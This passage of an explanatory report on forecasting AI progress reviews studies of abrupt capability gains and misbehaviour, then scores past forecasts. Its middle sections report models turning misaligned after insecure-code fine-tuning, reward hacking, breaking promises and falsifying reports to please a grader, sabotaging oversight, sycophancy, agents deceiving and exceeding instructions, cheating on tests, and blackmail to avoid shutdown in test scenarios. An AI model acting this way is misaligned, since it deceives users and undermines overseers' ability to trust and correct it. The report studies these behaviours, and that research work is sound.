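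The split also appeared in a language model. Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, reset part of it at random 80 times, and retrained each version on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the mix, most versions scored near zero. At 10 percent, some still scored near zero while others scored at chance or better. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored near chance or better. The versions that scored near zero had mostly failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so this experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

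Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts each. One task was to continue a repeated string. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely among models of the same size.

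In each case, the probability that the model gave to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. New attention patterns appeared at the same time. Attention is the part of a language model that controls how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. To solve the repetition task, a model needs one pattern that attends to the previous token and another that finds the last time the current token appeared and copies the token that followed it.

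Baherwani and colleagues tested whether these patterns caused the new ability. They copied the patterns from up to 16 attention heads (the units that compute attention) into the last saved copy of the model that lacked the ability, and this restored most of the missing performance. In a separate experiment on artificial data, networks with very long inputs had learned nothing after 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed attention towards the correct pattern, the networks learned almost immediately, so the slow part was finding that pattern. They suggest that each head gives training a separate chance to find it, which would explain why models with more heads tend to find it sooner.

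### Forecasting a probability of onset

If training runs acquire an ability by chance, a forecaster can give only a probability for any single run. As an invented example, suppose a company trains one model at each of four sizes, and the forecaster knows the true probability that a run of each size acquires the ability.

| Model | Chance that it has the ability | Chance that the ability first appears here |
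|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 27% |
| Third | 60% | 38% |
| Fourth | 90% | 23% |

The third model is the best single guess, but that guess would be wrong 62 percent of the time. The ability could also appear in the third model and be missing from the fourth, which might look like a testing error.

An ability may appear somewhere in the industry before it appears in a particular company's models. If five companies each train a model of the second size, and their results are independent, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one model has the ability. Companies use similar methods and data, so the real chance is probably lower. Even so, a company that waits for an ability to appear in its own models may be late to notice that it has become possible.

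Estimating the success rates is expensive because it takes many training runs. Even ten successes in ten runs, as with the larger Pythia models, are consistent with a true rate as low as 74 percent, and no company is likely to train ten copies of its largest model. Studying the numbers a model starts training from is unlikely to help either. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing one of those numbers by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as replacing them all.

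Broad measures of progress are easier to forecast because much of this randomness averages out. If a model has an independent 50 percent chance of acquiring each of 100 skills, it will usually acquire between 40 and 60 of them. This may be one reason the frontier trends look smoother than progress on many individual abilities.

### Measuring progress inside a network

An ability might develop inside a network before it shows up in test results. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, becomes able to solve new ones. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes earlier research in which the necessary internal structure formed gradually while test accuracy was still flat. Measuring that structure could give advance warning of the jump.

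Hong and Hong also trained a model with only 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare. Statistics on the words it produced showed a change from fragments to coherent words that was not visible in the loss curve. This is weak evidence that such changes can be forecast, because it comes from one small model and the statistics detected the change as it happened rather than beforehand.

The attention patterns in the Pythia models have the same drawback, because they appeared together with the ability. Baherwani and colleagues also identified the important heads by comparing copies from just before and just after the change. To use an internal measure as a warning, a developer would have to know what to look for before the model gained the ability. The developer might be able to learn this from a smaller model that acquires the same ability in the same way, but that would not work for an ability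 that no model has yet.

Grokking also differs from the sudden learning in Pythia, where the training loss itself drops. In grokking, the training loss is already low and only performance on new examples changes. A measure that gives warning of one may therefore not work for the other.

### Larger models, reinforcement learning and agents

The experiments on random starts used very small models and simple tasks. GPT-3, from 2020, had more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the study. Larger models acquired the simple abilities more reliably, so today's models may show little randomness on tasks like these. They could still show it on tasks they can barely do, but nobody has trained enough large models to check.

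The experiments also mostly concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. None varied the amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ruan and colleagues collected their last test models on 1 September 2024, eleven days before the first reasoning models came out, so their successful forecast did not cover the change that forecasters would most have wanted to predict. Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between pretraining loss and ability, since two models with the same loss can have very different skills after further training.

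Reinforcement learning might create thresholds of its own. If a model is rewarded only for completing all ten steps of a task, and gets each step right half the time, 1,000 attempts produce about one success to learn from. At 80 percent per step, they produce about 107. Training could therefore achieve almost nothing below a certain level of skill and then improve the model quickly above it. This is plausible, but confirming it would require repeated training runs with different amounts of practice.

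Agents add another source of sudden change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its memory. A developer can improve the harness overnight without retraining the model, and the improvement would not show up in the model's size or loss. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to predict agents' abilities less reliably, because agents have to combine many skills and fine-tuning on one task may improve only some of them.

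## Sudden changes in model behaviour: experiments and incidents

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can greatly change the rest of its behaviour, which developers usually expect to stay about the same. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. On unrelated questions, the model then sometimes gave answers about killing people or taking over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. A copy trained on secure code gave no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

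The rate of bad answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6 percent on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, training each open model twice with different random seeds. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so in both runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, so a developer who tried the insecure code on a small model first would probably have noticed nothing wrong. The size threshold didn't hold when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned.

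### When the change happens during training

Each training run on insecure code lasted about 40 steps, and Schreiber and Goldstein tested copies saved during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, stayed about as well aligned as the same model trained on secure code until step 8, then became much less aligned. By step 8 it had learned 93 percent of the task. The table shows the last saved copy without a statistically significant loss of alignment.

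| Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | step 8 | step 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | step 24 | step 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | no misalignment | step 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | no misalignment | step 32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no misalignment | step 28 |

The two runs of each model differed only in their random seed, but misalignment began in half the time in one Qwen3-235B run as in the other, and three other models became misaligned in only one of their two runs. A developer who tests every saved copy of a model can stop training in time, but couldn't have predicted the step at which misalignment would begin. The table may make the change look more sudden than it was, since even a slow decline becomes statistically significant at some particular step.

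Two other follow-ups looked for the transition inside the network. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), one found that models learned the internal direction behind misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. In the other, Arnold and Lörch found that the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push the model to change at each step, peaked well before the behaviour changed. The gradient norm may not be a reliable warning sign, however. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that gradient norms and similar measures changed only occasionally around the onset, and fluctuated whether a model was becoming more or less aligned. It also reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that this effect largely disappeared when the researchers corrected for a difference in length between the good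 and bad examples.

Other results suggest a more gradual change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment with training loss, which measures how much of the narrow task a model still has to learn. In most cases misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, and changing the learning schedule made little difference. But Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no correlation between alignment and task progress when they trained on code. The type of data may explain some of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested learning schedules on risky financial advice, which is closer to the test questions than code is. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on medical data, misalignment also appeared early, as the model learned the task. A change in behaviour may be easier to follow when the bad training data resemble the behaviour being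 tested.

### A signal that came before the behaviour

The best evidence of early warning comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They found a feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better, so it appears to be part of the cause of the misalignment.

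They then trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, varying the share that were bad. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. The feature was already clearly more active when 5 percent of the examples were bad, though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

This is a real advance signal, but, as with the attention patterns in the Pythia models, the researchers had to know about the change before they could find the signal. They picked the feature from about two million by comparing normal models with misaligned ones. The experiment also compared separate models trained on different amounts of bad data, so it doesn't show how many training steps ahead the signal would appear.

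Acting on such a signal may only postpone the problem. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method meant to prevent emergent misalignment by restricting selected features during training. It worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with continued training.

### Models that side with their grader

All these experiments used deliberately bad data. Misbehaviour can also arise from reward hacking, in which a model rewarded for passing automated tests exploits a flaw in them. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit flawed tests also began to misbehave elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect in a model trained to cheat on real coding problems. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored zero for misalignment on their main test.

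Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a more general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. An ordinary test can't reveal this tendency, because a model that seeks reward and a model that tries to do the task properly act alike whenever the grader rewards proper work. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

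The models came from the training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 24 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

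Testing the late checkpoint only when it believed honesty would be rewarded would have shown promise-breaking falling from 24 to 9 percent, suggesting that the model was improving. A propensity can therefore change a lot while a standard test suggests a change in the opposite direction.

The researchers also used harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, to track the tendency across four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 coding tests, it grew fairly steadily through the run, so a developer measuring it during that time could have anticipated it. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two. The method also takes a lot of computing, because it required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

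It isn't clear how general the result is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the finding for o3, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way will come to favour its grader.

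### Which traits spread

A theory of why traits spread could turn such measurements into forecasts. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as working out what the grader wants. A trick that works in only one environment spreads only when that environment comes up. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking prevails if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

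*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If training only makes successful behaviours more frequent, the equation reduces to

change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to occur alongside behaviour that is. In the paper's simplest experiment, traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and rarer when they correlated negatively.

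Steady selection can look like a jump. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model cheats in 0.1 percent of its attempts at a task, and that cheating earns the reward 80 percent of the time while honest work earns it 50 percent. If each round of training makes a behaviour more frequent in proportion to its success rate, the odds of cheating grow by 60 percent per round.

| Round | Attempts with cheating |
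|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 15 | 54% |
| 20 | 92% |

A developer who checked 100 attempts at round 5 would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no cheating, yet cheating would be the usual behaviour by round 15. With thousands of attempts per check, the developer could measure the early growth and extrapolate it, but the extrapolation holds only while the grader stays the same. If the developer repairs the tests so that cheating succeeds only 30 percent of the time, the odds of cheating shrink by 40 percent per round instead of growing. The calculation also requires some cheating at the start, because a trait that never occurs has no measurable covariance with reward.

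### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Misbehaviour can also appear suddenly just because more people use a model. If a model does something harmful once in a million answers, a test of 1,000 answers has about a 0.1 percent chance of including a case. A service that gives a billion answers a day would produce about 1,000 cases in that time. Users would see a new problem at launch, although the model hadn't changed since the test.

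Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for forecasting this. They estimate an elicitation probability *p* for each test query, meaning the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. Even a query that seems harmless may have a small but measurable *p*. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores

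log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a much larger number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a *p* of 0.01 percent and the worst of 1,000 has 0.1 percent. The method then predicts about 0.6 percent for the worst of 10,000 and 2 percent for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

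The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these larger errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

The researchers also applied the method to the model's behavioural tendencies. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give an assistant its role, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Even when no prompt in the small test made the model favour the bad option, the method could estimate how many prompts in the large set would. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

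An estimate that is off by a factor of 11 is still useful if the alternative is a test result of zero. But multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it acts freely, and Jones and colleagues never forecast beyond about a thousandfold increase in queries. They also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, but real users find new uses and attackers adapt. Most importantly, the method studies one finished model, so forecasters can use it to anticipate what that model will do at a larger scale but not how the next model will differ.

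### The sycophancy update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

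Unlike the changes in the experiments, this one reached ordinary users of a finished product, so a company can release a marked shift in propensity unintentionally. We can't tell from this incident how often that happens. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had received five major updates. If the withdrawn one is among them, the failure rate was one in five, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 72 percent.

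METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its instructions and also engaged in some deception. Calculating a rate would require a count of the tasks on which agents behaved well. Collecting more incidents wouldn't solve this problem, since a longer list next year could simply reflect wider use.

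### Cheating rates in standard tests

Standard tests do provide a rate, because every model faces the same tasks. In early December 2026, Gray Swan's figures for cheating ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent.

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, a wider gap than the one between the two Gemini 4 models. OpenAI had the lowest rate, weeks after it shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its results in alignment tests.

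The rates are averages over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in two and never in the rest would score 8 percent, the same as Gemini 4 Neon. Users of such a model might see no cheating or a great deal, depending on their work. The rates also depend on how well the tester detects cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its own counts of cheating by agents may leave out cases that its detection tool missed.

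### Why propensity has no steady trend

Ability can improve very predictably during reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found, across eight models and seven training algorithms, that the most important change in a model's parameters followed a nearly straight line. Extrapolating that line from early in the run recovered more than 96 percent of the final reasoning performance. Developers also consistently try to make each new model more capable. Their influence on propensities is less consistent, because they change graders, add safety training and fix the last model's faults, and each of these can reverse a trend.

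The effect of safety training is hard to predict. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model can avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. But training on such scenarios did not improve the models' results in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

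Training on a different kind of data generalized better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas. It matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and also did better in an audit. But training usually doesn't seem to generalize this well. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

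Details that seem minor can also affect behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The difference in documents led the models to adopt different values. Chance plays a part too. In a toy project, Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small model choose its own rewards in 60 training runs, all with the same starting model and prompts. The runs produced models with quite different personalities, from a Party loyalist to one that praised its own answers as worth full marks. Ordinary training gives the model much less choice, so this result probably overstates the role of chance in commercial systems.

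Some changes in propensity do last. The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues made early in training persisted through later reinforcement learning, and alignment kept improving. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewards traits such as truthfulness. On one open model the benefits spread to new subjects and to other alignment tests, but on other models they were much weaker. A developer that reuses the same model and training recipe may therefore be able to predict the result fairly well, while an outsider who knows only the previous model's score has much less information.

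## How forecasters of AI progress have scored

Since 2022, several groups have published numerical forecasts of AI progress, and enough outcomes are known to score some of them. Most of the forecasts were too low, which is more like economists failing to predict booms than failing to predict recessions. Some were too high, and hardly any were about sudden change.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people about dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

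| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A good forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to something that happens, but doing so four times out of four is a poor record. The four failures aren't independent, however, because language models improved faster than the participants expected, and this affected all four results, much as the 2009 crisis accounted for 40 of the 153 recessions.

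The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. So a general reluctance to expect progress does not explain their low forecasts for AI.

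Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual participants did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat the trend rule. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Accuracy on the short-term questions did not correlate with participants' views on long-term risks, so the scores do not show whose warnings about AI to believe.

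### Forecasts of FrontierMath scores

In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies. In the first survey, forecasters predicted the best score any AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The forecasters knew that the best score in April 2025 was 19 percent.

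| Date | Median expert forecast | Typical expert's middle range | Median public forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | 27% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 38% |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | 50% |

The middle range runs from the score that the typical expert gave a 75% chance of being exceeded to the score they gave a 25% chance. Superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'.

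Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panellist, compared such forecasts with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports that the best score was 40 percent at the end of 2025, just inside the experts' typical range. By September 2026 it was 94 percent, already above the top of their range for 2030. Todd himself had forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026.

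Part of the miss came from misjudging how test scores grow. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) multiply at a steady rate. Between April and December 2025, the odds for the best model rose nearly threefold, from 0.23 to 0.67. At that rate, the score would have reached about 67 percent by September 2026 and 93 percent by the end of 2027. The median expert forecast for that later date was 55 percent. Todd says he made a similar mistake in his own forecasts, because he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent.

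But progress on this test also sped up, so the curve explains only part of the miss. In the nine months to September 2026, the odds rose about 23-fold instead of threefold. A forecaster who had extended the 2025 curve perfectly would still have predicted a score of 94 percent more than a year later than it happened.

One useful clue came from Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath and checked how many problems any model had ever solved, even once. The share was 57 percent, at a time when a score of 70 percent still looked high for a single model. Problems that models solve occasionally are likely to be among those they soon solve reliably. Epoch AI also judged that about 20 percent of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of that time, so this clue also suggested a score well below 94 percent.

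### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Forecasters recruited by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, made better forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of 421 people with the results.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
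| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most of these forecasters came from AI Digest's newsletter and social media followers. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A group that expects fast progress will look skilled in any year when progress is fast, so one good year is weak evidence of skill. Within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

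Forecasters who expected faster progress on FrontierMath were not always more accurate. In February 2025, the 15 people who had answered *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, had a median forecast of 65.7 percent. This was 25 points too high, while LEAP's forecast was nine points too low. Another version of the Metaculus question, with 22 forecasters, ended at 42.4 percent, but a late estimate can draw on most of the year's results.

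### Time horizons and the choice of trend

LEAP's eighth survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate. The longest time horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates the achievement to April.

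The expert forecast implies a doubling every 216 days, almost exactly METR's trend since 2019. The faster trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would have given 5.8 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of 6 hours. Most experts therefore seem to have extended the older trend or reached the same answer another way.

Their longer forecast was even more cautious. The median expert expected a time horizon of eight hours by 2030, but even the older trend would reach eight hours in September 2027. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. These forecasts would come true only if progress slowed considerably, though an expert could reasonably expect some slowing.

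In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave a range of 15 to 40 hours, with a one-in-five chance of a result below it and the same chance of one above it. The next month, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon had doubled one and a quarter times in weeks, and one more doubling in the remaining ten months would bring it to her median.

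Cotra is a strong forecaster who came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. She probably underestimated the pace of progress. Extending METR's 131-day doubling trend from Opus 4.5 gives a time horizon of about 42 hours by the end of 2026, just above her range. By March she had raised her guess to over 100 hours.

Todd made the same compromise in early 2025, when nobody yet knew whether the faster trend after 2024 would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two trends. This was sensible because, by the earlier calculation, even monthly measurements would take about eight months to confirm a speed-up of this kind. Forecasters who wait for that evidence will be too low after every acceleration, but forecasting a speed-up sooner will sometimes mean extending a lucky run of results.

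### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known forecasts of very fast progress come from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, divided actual progress by predicted progress on each measure and found that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent when more data came in, and an August 2026 update put it at 70 to 90 percent.

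The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. It also predicted OpenAI's $500 billion valuation about four months too early. But it slightly underestimated OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and Todd notes that by September 2026 the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year instead of the predicted $38 billion.

Even if progress has run at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the scenario may still have been one of the better forecasts, because more cautious forecasters often made larger errors. By its authors' account, the 65 percent figure would put the rapid automation they had set in 2027 between late 2027 and mid-2029. Todd adds that the scenario described the course its authors thought most likely, rather than a median forecast. Delays can easily be longer than speed-ups, so the median date is later than the most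 likely one, and such a scenario should usually turn out somewhat too fast.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible, but it did not happen. Between December 2024 and November 2025, the best time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about five hours, or one doubling every four months. That was fast, but no faster than the trend since 2024. However, a forecast that an outcome is plausible is hard to score because it gives no probability.

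Company leaders have made bolder forecasts. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. At that point, the best models still failed half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months, since that is how long such predictions have usually taken to come true. He derived this rule after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new forecasts.

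### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. Todd reports that the respondents' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054.

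In September 2026, AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other open problems, in 372 papers by Aaronson's count (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). The researchers' median forecast was therefore about 28 years too late, which became clear less than two years after they made it.

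Other groups expected a solution sooner, but not this soon. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts on the Millennium problems in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040, and 20 percent by 2030, according to Aigazine. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent and another quarter gave less than 30 percent. Todd gave 7 percent for the end of 2027, which has a Brier score of 0.86, worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50 percent to everything.

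As late as June 2026, the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035. That question is stricter, since the AI has to work alone and a mathematics journal has to publish the proof. Those requirements could add a few years, but probably not nine.

The historical base rate did not help. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, which suggests about a 9 percent chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2027. Todd's 7 percent was close to that. But a base rate is reliable only if the future resembles the period it comes from, and the means of solving problems had changed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interviewer asked whether this change made the question harder.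 The superforecaster replied that it hadn't felt harder, and that only the eventual accuracy of the forecasts could show whether it was.

Many forecasters also expected a wide gap between solving test problems and finding new proofs, and Todd says he was one of them. One mathematician on the LEAP panel doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that it requires creativity that doesn't come from patterns in language. But AI reached 94 percent on FrontierMath and solved its first Millennium problem in the same month, so a high test score would have given almost no warning of the solution.

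Counting solved problems would not have given much more warning. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, the answer for 1 May 2026 was one or fewer. Five months later, OpenAI released its hundreds of solutions. The underlying ability may have grown more gradually than this suggests, because a company can collect results for months and publish them all at once, but the change was still sudden to people outside OpenAI. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses that week, including one from Tim Santens, who wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction".

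A few people did expect it. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who made such a prediction in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". One correct prediction among many public statements doesn't show that Schmidt has a better method, and anyone choosing whom to believe in 2025 would have had little reason to pick him.

### How quickly forecasters change their minds

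Economists absorb bad news gradually, so one revision of a growth forecast partly predicts the next. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts much more abruptly.

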